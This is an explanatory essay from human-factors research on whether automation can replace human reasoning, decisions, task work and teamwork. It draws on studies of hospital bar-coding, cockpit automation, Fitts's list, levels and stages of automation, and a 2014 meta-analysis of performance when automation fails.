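# Whether automation can substitute for human reasoning, decisions, task work and teamwork

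## What does it mean for a machine to replace human work?

Automation means that a machine carries out a function that a person has performed or could perform. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, an infusion pump delivers a drug at a set rate, and a language model writes code that an engineer would otherwise have written. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, uses a narrower definition that covers only functions a human "formerly" carried out. The wider definition also includes work that a person could do but no employer would pay for, such as rereading every patient's notes once an hour.

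Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked for decades what happens to the rest of a job when a machine takes over part of it. The answer depends a good deal on what "replace" means.

### Two senses of substitution

A machine substitutes for a person in output when it produces the result that the person used to produce. It substitutes without side effects when everything around it also works as before. The claim that machines can substitute without side effects is much stronger, and human-factors researchers generally reject it as the "substitution myth" because, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

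Measured by output, machines have clearly replaced many workers in merchant shipping. Lee and Seppelt report in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that 8 to 12 people can now run a cargo ship or oil tanker that needed 30 to 40 four decades earlier. But crews also do useful work outside their formal tasks. When mariners plot a position on a paper chart, they also check one another's plots, admit their doubts and train their juniors. An electronic chart does the plotting and removes the occasion for these other activities. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the satellite positioning signal failed and the electronic chart went on displaying a position estimated from speed and heading. The crew followed it for more than 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Lee and Seppelt think that losing informal checks makes such errors harder to catch.

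The two claims need different tests. To test substitution in output, a researcher gives the machine and the person the same inputs and compares the results. Even repeated success in this comparison wouldn't show how the machine would affect the workplace, so testing substitution without side effects requires observing the whole workplace before and after the machine is introduced, including the parts its designers didn't mean it to affect.

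Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, made a before-and-after comparison of this kind in US veterans' hospitals. The hospitals had introduced software with which a nurse scans a patient's wristband and then each medicine. The software compares drug, dose and time with the doctor's order, warns of a mismatch and records a matching dose as given. One observer followed 7 nurses for 21 hours before the change, at one hospital, and 26 nurses for 60 hours after it, at three. Several things around the scanning had changed:

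- The software dropped some overdue medicines from its list, which took nurses by surprise.
- Nurses and physicians coordinated less well.
- Nurses cut corners at busy times, for example by typing in a patient's number instead of scanning the wristband.
- Punctuality, which the software recorded, gained priority over work that it did not record.
- Unusual orders became laborious. A pharmacist spent 17 minutes splitting one gradually decreasing dose into 14 scannable orders, where a pharmacist's estimate for the old procedure was under a minute.

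A test of whether the scanner matches codes correctly would have found none of these effects. But the researchers set out to find negative effects and collected no data on medication errors, so they could not say whether patients were safer on balance. They also thought that none of the five effects is inherent in bar coding, and that better design, policies and training could probably reduce or remove them. Their observations on the wards still refute the claim that everything else stays the same when a machine takes over a task.

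### The joint system

The scanner alone is too small a unit for a before-and-after comparison. The usual unit is the joint system, which is the people and machines doing a job, judged on their performance together. Hollnagel, who writes on cognitive systems engineering, the branch of human factors that uses this unit, defines such a system by what it does rather than by what its parts are. The result of the comparison can depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. A nurse and a scanner may do very well together at matching drugs to orders, but the same software looks worse if the system also includes the physician, because the physician no longer has the chart at the bedside.

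Woods, in the 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, described designers who built an expert program, called it "the system" and considered it effective if its answers were usually correct. They left the human user to collect data for the program and filter out its bad answers. Woods proposed judging the human and the program together, with the aim that the pair should do better than either could alone, and warned that a badly arranged pair might do worse than the program by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) also raise the question of what to judge in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which applies the experience of safety engineers in fields such as aircraft flight control to AI safety frameworks. The first of their four questions is "What is the system?"

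### Four kinds of work

A joint system does several kinds of work at once. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) criticizes the common scales of automation for encouraging designers to treat task work, teamwork, reasoning, decisions and actions as equivalent. Actions can be counted as task work, so only four of these terms need definitions.

Task work is the activity that directly produces the result, such as flying the aircraft or giving the drug. Teamwork is what several parties do to coordinate their task work, such as informing one another, cross-checking, helping and handing over. Reasoning is working out what is true, or what follows from what is known. A decision is a choice about what will be done, made with some authority, for which someone is answerable.

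These categories overlap because they sort activities by different features. Task work and teamwork differ in purpose, while reasoning and decisions differ in whether they settle a belief or a course of action. A doctor's diagnosis is therefore both reasoning and task work, and two nurses trying to work out why a patient is restless are doing both reasoning and teamwork.

Some of these categories also overlap in practice. Patterson and colleagues' hospital study used a model of expert judgement called recognition-primed decision making, in which an expert under time pressure draws on past cases and takes an early option that looks workable, without fully comparing the alternatives. In this model, there may be no point where reasoning ends and deciding begins, so a designer who wants to automate only the reasoning may be unable to separate the two. Task work and teamwork also overlap. When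 a nurse writes down a dose, they complete the task and also tell the next nurse not to give it again.

The distinction between reasoning and decisions matters most when authority is involved. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, separate performing a task from having authority over it and from being accountable for it. An AI system may complete a series of technical actions without any authority to determine a patient's care. Bradshaw and colleagues go further and say that only people can bear responsibility for consequences. In principle, then, a machine's recommendation becomes a decision only when someone with authority adopts it, though that person may not really be free to refuse.

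### An example from a hospital ward

An invented but ordinary hospital case involves all four kinds of work. Two days after abdominal surgery, a patient is sweating and keeps trying to get out of bed. The monitor readings are within limits, but the nurse thinks something is wrong and calls the doctor. The doctor examines the patient, reads the blood results and concludes that an infection has probably spread from the wound. The laboratory will need at least a day to identify the bacterium, so the doctor decides to start an antibiotic and fluids now, with less fluid than usual because the patient has a weak heart. The nurse sets the infusion pump. A pharmacist verifies the order, a second nurse checks the drug and the rate, and at the end of the shift the first nurse tells the next one what to watch for.

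| Piece of the work | Kind of work | What a machine could take over | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the abnormal sign | Reasoning, as part of task work | Watching the measured signs without a break and raising an alert | Seeing what no sensor measures; judging which alerts matter |
| Diagnosing the cause | Reasoning | Ranking the likely causes from the record | Examining the patient; supplying facts that the record lacks |
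| Choosing the treatment | Decision | Recommending a treatment, or ordering it under a standing rule | Authority over the order or the rule, and someone to answer for it |
| Setting the pump | Task work | Taking the rate straight from the electronic order | Connecting the right line to the right patient; seeing that the drug is flowing |
| Informing and checking | Teamwork | Sending messages; matching the drug against the order | Asking whether the order makes sense; knowing who has understood what |

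Noticing involves more than measurement, though it looks like the easiest piece to hand over because monitors already measure pulse and blood pressure. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies and found 37 signs that make nurses worry. They range from noisy breathing and clammy skin to a look in the patient's eyes, or the nurse being convinced that something is wrong without being able to say why. Nurses can become worried before any vital sign changes.

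An AI system called CONCERN uses this. It computes an hourly risk score from the pattern of nurses' records, such as how often and when they check a patient, rather than by examining the patient as a nurse does. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* describes the score as green, yellow or red. In a randomised trial with about 60,000 patients, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system than without it. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that patients under CONCERN were roughly 25% more likely to go to intensive care, and quotes the lead researcher, Sarah Rossetti, as saying that the system would not work without the nurses' input.

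CONCERN seems mostly to replace a piece of teamwork: it passes a nurse's worry to the rest of the team, but the nurse still has to notice the problem. On a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Electronic records lack cues that stand out in the same way, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, and colleagues rarely read the comments that nurses enter. If a hospital cut nurses' rounds because it took the trial as proof that software can notice deterioration, it would probably cut off the system's own input. The trial is good evidence for the joint system of software and nurses that it tested.

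Checking also involves hidden work. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where the hospital brought in bar-code scanning to enforce the second check on each medicine. Scanning can confirm that the drug matches the order, but it also created new work. Staff had to print fresh wristbands on printers that often failed, find an available laptop, and cope with labels that spilt liquid medicine had made unreadable.

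A real case from the veterans' hospitals resembles the invented one. A patient arrived with chest pain, and the physician entered two urgent drugs into the computer without otherwise telling the nurse. Before computerised ordering, the nurse would have seen a red code on the outside of the chart. The nurse expected such an order but found nothing in the scanning software, which did not display orders until a pharmacist had verified them. The nurse then checked the ordering system and found both drugs there. The nurse gave one immediately, borrowing it from another patient's drawer, but could not record it. When the nurse scanned the drug hours later, the software logged the time of the scan as the time of the dose. The patient was not harmed, but Patterson and colleagues point out that someone else might have given the drug a second time, or a physician might have raised the dose based on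 the wrong time.

### How a well-tested machine can make a ward less safe

In the chest-pain case, the software worked as designed, and the danger came from what other people might do with its records. A machine whose errors are known and rare can pose a similar danger, because the ward's safety depends on how people respond to those errors.

Suppose that an alert system misses 100 of every 1,000 emergencies, that a nurse working alone misses 80, and that staff respond whenever either of them raises the alarm. The share of emergencies that everyone misses is then

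P(machine misses) × P(nurse misses, given that the machine has missed).

The machine's 10% miss rate and the nurse's 8% come from separate tests. If their errors are independent, the ward misses 0.8% of emergencies, or 8 in 1,000. But neither test measured how often the nurse misses an emergency that the machine has also missed. If the nurse comes to treat the machine's silence as a sign that all is well, that rate may rise towards 100%, and the ward then misses close to 100 emergencies in 1,000, more than the nurse missed alone. The figures are invented, but the gap in the evidence is real, and a forecast for the ward can be badly wrong even when both test results are accurate.

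*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten historical intensive-care cases each. Participants rated their concern for each patient without AI, with a predicted probability of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both. With the most accurate predictions, they separated emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did unaided. With the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse. A loss of more than 100% means that they worried more about the stable patients than about the emergencies. Nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, so the misleading predictions had impaired an ability that participants already had. The AI notes did little to prevent this, even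 where, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the data in them did not support the prediction.

Most of the participants were students, and nobody's life was at stake. The percentages also describe the best and the worst predictions, so they do not show whether a ward would gain or lose overall. That would depend on how often the predictions were misleading, which would happen less with a better algorithm. But the result is evidence against the assumption that a competent person working with the machine will catch what it misses.

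Few studies have tested the whole arrangement of people and AI working together. El Arab and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2026 for AI agents in nursing, meaning systems that pursue a goal through several steps and adjust as they go. Of 28 reports, 13 described systems that clearly met this definition, and only two of those evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. None of the 28 tested what happens after an AI error, when someone has to take responsibility and correct it.

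## Why do human-factors researchers call simple substitution a myth?

Designers compared people with machines task by task long before hospitals had AI systems to test. The best-known comparison is a list of eleven statements that the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues drew up in 1951. Much of the case against simple substitution began as an argument against using this list to design work.

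### Fitts's list

Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, were planning research for the future of US air traffic control, and they had to guess what people would still do in it. They set out what people and the machines of the day each seemed to do better:

| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
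| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
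| Inductive reasoning, which draws general principles from many observations | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

The list lends itself to a simple method of function allocation, which is deciding which of a system's functions go to people and which to machines. The designer divides the job into functions, compares a person with a machine on each one, and gives it to whichever does it better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reports that a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found designers still used the list and its variants more than any other technique. Some later designers let the assignment change during the work, so that a task could go to whoever was free. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that even this flexible version overlooks how many functions people and machines share.

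Fitts and colleagues were more careful than those who later built a method on their list. The original list covered only "present-day machines", because nobody could foresee what engineers would build. Fitts and colleagues also doubted that a person could watch an automatic system for hours and then take over when it failed, so they proposed that machines monitor people instead. For example, a machine could make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

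Fitts and colleagues had also noticed a side effect of new equipment. Air traffic control centres had introduced new flight progress boards, which controllers used to track flights. The boards automated nothing, but in most centres the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. Assistants therefore could not help with many parts of the work, and they learnt little of the controller's job while doing their own. The older boards had suited on-the-job training well. The researchers thought that the aviation authority might soon have to set up special schools for controllers. Comparing how clearly the two boards displayed a flight would not have revealed this need.

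### The argument in steps

Sarter, Woods and Billings gave the substitution myth its name in *Automation Surprises*, a 1997 handbook chapter titled after events in which a machine does something its users did not expect. Woods and several co-authors developed the argument over the following years. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Activities in a work system depend on one another. One person needs what another knows, notices or finishes.
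2. When a machine takes over one activity, the people doing the others have to know, say and do different things, or do them at different times.
3. People adapt, with new routines, shortcuts and skills.
4. A comparison of person and machine on the isolated activity leaves all of this out, so it does not predict how the whole system will perform.

Automating a task can change what people need to know. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, point out that automation can silently compensate for trouble such as ice on one wing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft. A human pilot would have mentioned that the aircraft was getting hard to hold. With the autopilot steering, the crew need a display that shows them this.

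Adapting to new equipment can take a lot of work even when the equipment functions properly. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) recalls a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of anaesthesia teams who had received a new monitoring system for heart operations. The teams could not easily follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the system's standard displays. Before each operation, technicians therefore set up a screen that staff came to call "normal". They plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, set the sensors to zero, assigned the channels to a particular window and brought up that window.

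Workarounds like this one also make it harder to judge whether an installation has succeeded. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that many joint systems perform adequately only because people are resourceful in dealing with machines that do not communicate or cooperate. If they are right, good results after automation are weak evidence that the machine fits the work well, because people may be compensating for a poor fit. They want designers to make machines observable, so that users can see what a machine is doing and will do next, and directable, so that users can redirect it while it works.

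The title of Dekker and Woods's *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) uses the common nickname for Fitts's list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argue that dividing work by "who does what" cannot succeed, because the real effects of automation are qualitative, in that it transforms how people work and makes them change their skills and routines. They say designers should instead ask how to make people and machines get along.

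The four steps support a somewhat weaker conclusion, that an allocation is incomplete until the designer has worked out its effects on everyone else. Somebody must still choose one. A hospital has to decide whether the nurse or the electronic order sets an infusion pump before it can plan how the two will coordinate. De Winter and Dodou cite a similar objection from Lintern, who thought that researchers could not abandon function allocation if they wanted engineers to listen to them.

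### Eight expected benefits

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* treats substitution as one of several related mistakes. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote it in response to a 2012 report on military autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. They also reject the ideas that autonomy is a single property, that it can usefully be divided into levels, that it is a component one can install, and that a machine can be autonomous in every situation. Nor do they accept that full autonomy would remove the need for collaboration, or that full autonomy is always possible and desirable.

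Several of these criticisms rest on a distinction between being able to do a job unaided and being free to do it without outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than the agency let them. Because a failure would have been so costly, a sizeable team of engineers directed them in detail. A test of the rovers' abilities would not have predicted how many people it took to run them.

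Bradshaw and colleagues argue that the substitution myth is appealing because, to an outside observer, a person with a good tool seems to do the same task faster or better. But the person using the tool is often doing a different task. For example, someone with a household robot no longer does the chore but has to set goals for the robot, check its progress and correct it. O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the machines* quotes a similar remark by Woods that people picture "a machine alone rapt in thought and action", when its subtasks take place among other tasks and other people.

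As evidence against the myth, Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce a table from the 1997 chapter, with some later wording. It sets eight benefits that designers expected from automation against what researchers found:

| Expected benefit | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Machine activity replaces human activity and performance rises | Practice changes, along with people's roles and familiar habits |
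| The machine takes work off people | People get new mental work, often at bad moments, and organisations use the gain to demand more |
| The machine directs attention to the right answer | People have more activities to follow and find it harder to put them together |
| People need less knowledge | People need new knowledge and skills, and may lack the context for a decision |
| The machine works on its own | Success depends on how well it works with people and other machines |
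| People need the same feedback as before | People need new kinds of feedback for their new roles |
| The machine adds flexibility | Extra features, options and modes bring new demands, new errors and new ways to fail |
| People make fewer errors | People and machines both err, their coordination breaks down in new ways, and machines can hide information that people need |

Bradshaw and colleagues call the right-hand column empirical results, but it does not show how often each effect occurs, how large it is, or which kinds of automation produce it. Some entries are closer to general principles than to findings.

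Some of the evidence behind the table comes from research on airline cockpits, in which Woods and Sarter drew on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. The evidence is especially clear for the row on knowledge. Airlines had bought automated aircraft partly hoping to spend less on expertise, but training managers said the systems took longer to teach than the time they had. One manager said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. Airlines taught a basic set of autopilot modes (the settings that determine what the autopilot controls and how) and left pilots to learn the others on the job. The basic set differed between airlines.

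Woods and Sarter also reported that cockpit automation had brought economic and safety benefits, and that most breakdowns between crew and machine had no significant consequences. They were looking for coordination problems and did not estimate whether the gains outweighed the losses, so an airline could accept everything in the table and still be right to buy the autopilot. Their findings are strong evidence that side effects occur in cockpits and that designers failed to foresee some of them.

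### How large are the side effects?

A simple sum helps to separate the dispute about whether side effects exist from the dispute about their size:

change in the system's performance = direct gain on the task + change in everything else.

Function allocation by Fitts's list estimates the direct gain from giving a task to a machine. It leaves out the indirect effect on other people's work, which would have to be zero for the machine to be a simple substitute. In an invented example, a machine saves one worker 30 minutes a shift but adds 4 minutes of checking for each colleague who depends on that worker. With five such colleagues, the workplace saves 10 minutes a shift. With eight, it loses 2. Comparing only the worker and the machine would show a gain of 30 minutes in both cases.

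Hollnagel and Dekker say that one part can replace another only if the parts do not interact and there is no appreciable wear and tear. They add that interaction rules out simple substitution "almost by definition". This wording makes the argument look more secure than it is. If interdependence means that changing one part affects another, then some side effect is trivially guaranteed. Whether the effect is big enough to matter is a factual question, and the answer varies between jobs.

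Automatic lifts are about as close to simple substitution as everyday life offers. An attendant used to drive the car and work the doors, and passengers now press a button. Hardly anyone else in the building depended on how the attendant drove, and the shaft, fixed floors and locked doors prevent most unexpected situations. Attendants also helped people with luggage and noticed strangers, and a passenger in a stuck lift now needs an alarm or a telephone. Still, an engineer who had compared only the driving would have predicted the effects of the change fairly well.

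On an ordinary day, an automatic telephone exchange connects calls as a switchboard operator did, and the caller only has to learn to dial. But Fitts and colleagues reported that automatic exchanges had broken down completely when disasters overloaded them and that, according to informed opinion, human operators would have got at least some of the calls through. They were unsure how far this generalised, and suggested checking it against records from wartime, floods and partial power failures. If they were right, replacing operators made the telephone less reliable in emergencies, when people most needed it, and a trial on ordinary days would have missed the problem.

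Bradshaw and colleagues concede that designers can make a good case for minimising human involvement in some manufacturing jobs. They contrast these jobs with military drones, planetary rovers, underwater vehicles and disaster robots, all of which had experts in crucial roles at the time of writing. A factory can fence off a machine and standardise what reaches it, which removes much of the interdependence before the machine starts work. Redesigning the workplace may therefore contribute as much to some successful substitutions as the machine's capability does.

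A fair test of the argument would have to measure interdependence before the machine arrives, because a researcher who infers it from the side effects afterwards can never be wrong. An observer might count how often colleagues question, check, wait for or learn from the person whose task the machine will take over. If the argument is right, side effects should be larger where those counts are higher. The argument would be weakened if machines repeatedly took over closely connected tasks and the colleagues' work, messages and errors stayed much the same, in emergencies as well as on quiet days. It would also be weakened if scores from isolated tests predicted the whole system's performance equally well for closely and loosely connected tasks.

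The observer would have to record how people work as well as what they achieve. Otherwise a defender of the argument could say that people had adapted whenever results were good and had not adapted whenever results were bad. De Winter and Dodou similarly argue that theories stressing how people and machines complement each other are hard to refute, because researchers cannot compare how well they fit data.

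The bar-coding study in veterans' hospitals fits the prediction that side effects occur in closely connected work. But Patterson and colleagues did not study a loosely connected task for comparison, so their results cannot show that side effects increase as work becomes more closely connected.

### The defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory that explains how engineers have already divided functions between people and machines, rather than as a design method. They argue that it meets six criteria: its assumptions are plausible, it agrees with what is known, people can understand it, it is simple, it describes existing systems, and it applies to new ones. They argue that it does so mainly because it captures what they regard as the most important regularity of automation, which is that engineers automate a function when a machine surpasses people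 at it and otherwise have little reason to. In aviation, for example, machines mostly collect data and carry out routine control, while people diagnose and plan.

This reasonably explains why the list has lasted, but it barely addresses the substitution argument. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that the list leaves out the connections between functions, the organisation around them, and what people learn over time. A theory can correctly predict that an airline will automate altitude control without predicting what the crew will then fail to notice.

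Their claim that critics have described the 1951 report inaccurately is better supported. They point out that it discussed loss of skill, poor monitoring and the difficulty of taking over in an emergency decades before these became standard objections to automation. A recent criticism also supports this claim. Hollnagel and Dekker attribute to Fitts the complaint that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", but the sentence comes from an early nineteenth-century textbook on mechanics. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, quoted it in the foreword to illustrate an outlook that the field was abandoning in favour of fitting machines to people.

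An older objection is that people and machines shouldn't be compared in the same terms. As de Winter and Dodou recount, Jordan argued in 1963 that the facts in every version of the list were correct, but that describing people in the same terms as machines makes people replaceable. Once someone can specify exactly how a person performs a function, an engineer can in principle build a machine to perform it. Fitts had raised the same difficulty in 1962, when he wrote that failing to build a machine as good as a person at some function only showed ignorance of how the person did it. He called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". If that is right, the list of things people do better reflects the limits of engineering at the time it was written and should shrink as engineers learn more.

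The list of abilities in which people surpass machines has shrunk. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, called Fitts's list "well out of date" because sensors and computers had clearly overtaken people in many of the abilities that Fitts credited to them. De Winter and Dodou also accepted that machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, but maintained that people in highly automated systems still kept track of the overall situation. That part of their defence was based on the machines of 2011, and general-purpose AI has since weakened it. A designer could revise the list and allocate functions as before, but the new list, though more accurate about people and machines, would be no more informative about the side effects of automation.

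### What depends on the machine's abilities

In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues predicted that for the foreseeable future even the brightest machines would remain "limited in the generality, if not the depth" of their inference, adaptation, social abilities and senses. They expected people, though fallible, to keep a richer range of ways to reason, observe and learn. This prediction is separate from their argument about substitution, though readers can easily confuse the two.

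The prediction depends on how capable machines become, and it has held up poorly for inference, since a single general-purpose model can now write software, answer medical questions and work on mathematics problems. Machines' social abilities, senses and adaptability are harder to judge as a group, because a system may do well in conversation and poorly in an unfamiliar room. But people who reject the substitution myth only because machines are narrow now have much less support for their view.

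The four-step argument does not depend on automation being narrow. Even a flawless flight progress board would have hidden the controller's work from the assistant if the board stood in the wrong place. In some settings, more capable machines have required people to learn more. Johnson and Vera (2019) note that pilots typically need longer training to qualify on more advanced airliners. They conclude that the more intelligent machines are, the better they need to be at working with people.

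Researchers now apply the argument to generative AI, though often with evidence about opinions rather than measured effects. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, analysed more than 120 articles by people who design how users interact with software, and 62 Reddit posts with their 1,575 comments. Most expected AI to save time on repetitive work. Some doubted it, and one thought that verifying the AI's output cancelled the saving. Such checking is the kind of side effect the argument predicts, but the study did not measure how long it took. *Impacts of machine learning on work* also draws on published articles rather than observed workplaces, and reaches the related conclusion that automating tasks is not the same as automating work.

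A machine's abilities can still affect the size of the side effects. If a model's output rarely needs correction, its users may spend less time checking it. An autopilot that warned the crew early that it was having trouble controlling the aircraft would restore some of the communication they lost when it replaced a human colleague. If a machine takes over a whole group of connected activities, people no longer have to coordinate them, so fewer people have to adapt. The side effects then depend mainly on how that group of activities connects with the rest of the work.

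## Does it matter which stage of the work is automated?

A designer automating a job must choose how much of it the machine will do. A cockpit aid could detect ice on the aircraft and leave the rest to the pilots, or it could also recommend a response or carry one out. Since the 1970s, human-factors researchers have tried to put these choices in order and predict which make it hardest for people to cope when something goes wrong.

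### A scale of ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, along with the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Their ten levels of automation became a standard way to describe how people and computers share control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used roughly this version in 2000:

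| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
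| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale makes clear whether the operator or the computer makes the final decision. If the operator does nothing, the computer takes no action at level 5 but acts at level 6. However, the levels all concern choosing and acting, and none specifies who assessed the situation. For example, a level 4 aid could suggest a response to icing whether it had diagnosed the icing itself or the pilots had diagnosed it and entered the diagnosis.

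Bradshaw and colleagues object that such scales treat task work, teamwork, reasoning and decisions as equivalent. They also raise six other objections. It isn't always clear which of two actions is the higher level, and a level means little without the task and its context. The scales make simultaneous activities look like a sequence, and they cover how work is divided but not how team members support one another. They don't help designers make a machine usable and understandable, and they give software engineers little to build from.

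The Defense Science Board had reached a similar view in its 2012 report. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers can share each one differently from moment to moment. The board advised the US Department of Defense to stop debating definitions of levels. It partly blamed readers, who had often misread Sheridan's scale to mean that a whole vehicle operates at one level.

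### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the idea of levels separately to four stages, based on a simple model of how a person handles information:

1. Acquiring information, for example by sensing, filtering or highlighting it.
2. Analysing it, for example by combining several readings into a diagnosis or a forecast.
3. Selecting an action.
4. Carrying the action out.

A machine can do much of the work at one stage and little at another. For example, it might diagnose a fault and leave the choice of remedy to a person, or a person might diagnose the fault and the machine then select the standard remedy.

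An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in 2001 shows the difference between the second and third stages. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes it as a comparison of two aids for pilots whose aircraft was icing up. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots with a wrong aid did worse than with none, especially if it gave recommendations. Some pilots followed the recommendations even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that they were wrong.

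The stages address part of Bradshaw and colleagues' objection. They separate analysis from choice, which is close to the distinction between reasoning and decisions, and they separate both from carrying out the action. However, they leave out teamwork. A nurse's handover or a co-pilot's cross-check can involve all four stages, but the model describes a single process of handling information, not how colleagues work together. The stages also do not show who has authority. "Selecting an action" covers both a machine that recommends a treatment and one that orders it, and only the level of automation within that stage shows whether the person or the machine makes the final decision. The stages also suggest a sequence, although an experienced person may recognise a situation and know what to do at the same moment.

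### The 2014 meta-analysis

Researchers combine stages and levels into what they call the degree of automation. One system has a higher degree than another if it automates a later stage, or the same stage at a higher level, or both. The ranking is only partial. For example, there is no common unit for comparing a fully automatic diagnosis with a slight hint about what to do, so nobody can say which is more automated.

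Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues used this ranking in a 2014 meta-analysis to test what they called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. They predicted that a higher degree of automation would improve performance and reduce workload while the automation worked, but leave people worse off when it failed. They also expected a higher degree of automation to reduce situation awareness, which is knowing the current state of the process, what it means and what will happen next.

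They found 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. In each one they ranked the conditions by degree, with manual work at the bottom, and then ranked the same conditions by result. Two conditions received different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Otherwise they tied. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Leaving aside a correction for ties, the formula is

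τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher rank on the measure, −1 means that every increase went with a lower one, and 0 means no consistent relation. They averaged tau across the experiments that had recorded each measure and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction:

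| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages have the predicted sign, but the evidence for them is uneven. It is strong for the benefit to routine performance, while the average for workload just misses the usual significance threshold of .05. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose steeply in two and showed no relation in four. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. The tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p values, to about .06 for performance after a failure and .10 for situation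 awareness.

The situation awareness measure was also broad. It included participants' answers to direct questions about the state of the system, and errors, such as following wrong advice, from which the researchers inferred that someone had lost track of that state. A study could therefore count as evidence of lost awareness even if nobody asked the participants what they knew.

### The boundary between analysing and choosing

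Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that supported analysis with automation that also selected or carried out actions. In these six, the average tau rose to .68 for routine performance and was −.90 for performance after a failure, compared with −.337 overall. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable when they no longer choose the actions themselves. They argued that choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation, much as people remember words better after producing them than after only reading them. They recommended that people keep some part in selecting and carrying out actions where taking over by hand is a serious concern.

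The recommendation is plausible, but there is very little evidence for the figure of −.90. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed by hand after the automation broke down. Both came from the same Berlin laboratory, and two of its members were among the four people who carried out the meta-analysis.

One of the two is the first experiment of Manzey and colleagues. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, where valves leaked or jammed and sensors failed. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three had an aid for part of the time:

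- The first aid diagnosed the fault.
- The second aid diagnosed the fault and listed what to do.
- The third aid did both and, once the student confirmed, carried out the steps.

The session had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first block and again in the last, after the aids were removed.

While the aids worked, students who had one diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% in the manual group. Students with the third aid took 21 seconds on average to identify a fault, and the other two aided groups took 28. Once the aids were no longer available, students who had used the first or second aid kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, presumably because they had practised. Students who had used the third aid did slightly worse than at the start. The groups did not differ reliably in how accurately they diagnosed faults by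 hand.

The loss appeared only among students whose aid carried out the actions as well as selecting them, and not among those who performed the selected actions by hand. That is one stage later than the boundary Onnasch and colleagues drew. The experiment supports keeping people involved in carrying out actions at least as much as in choosing them.

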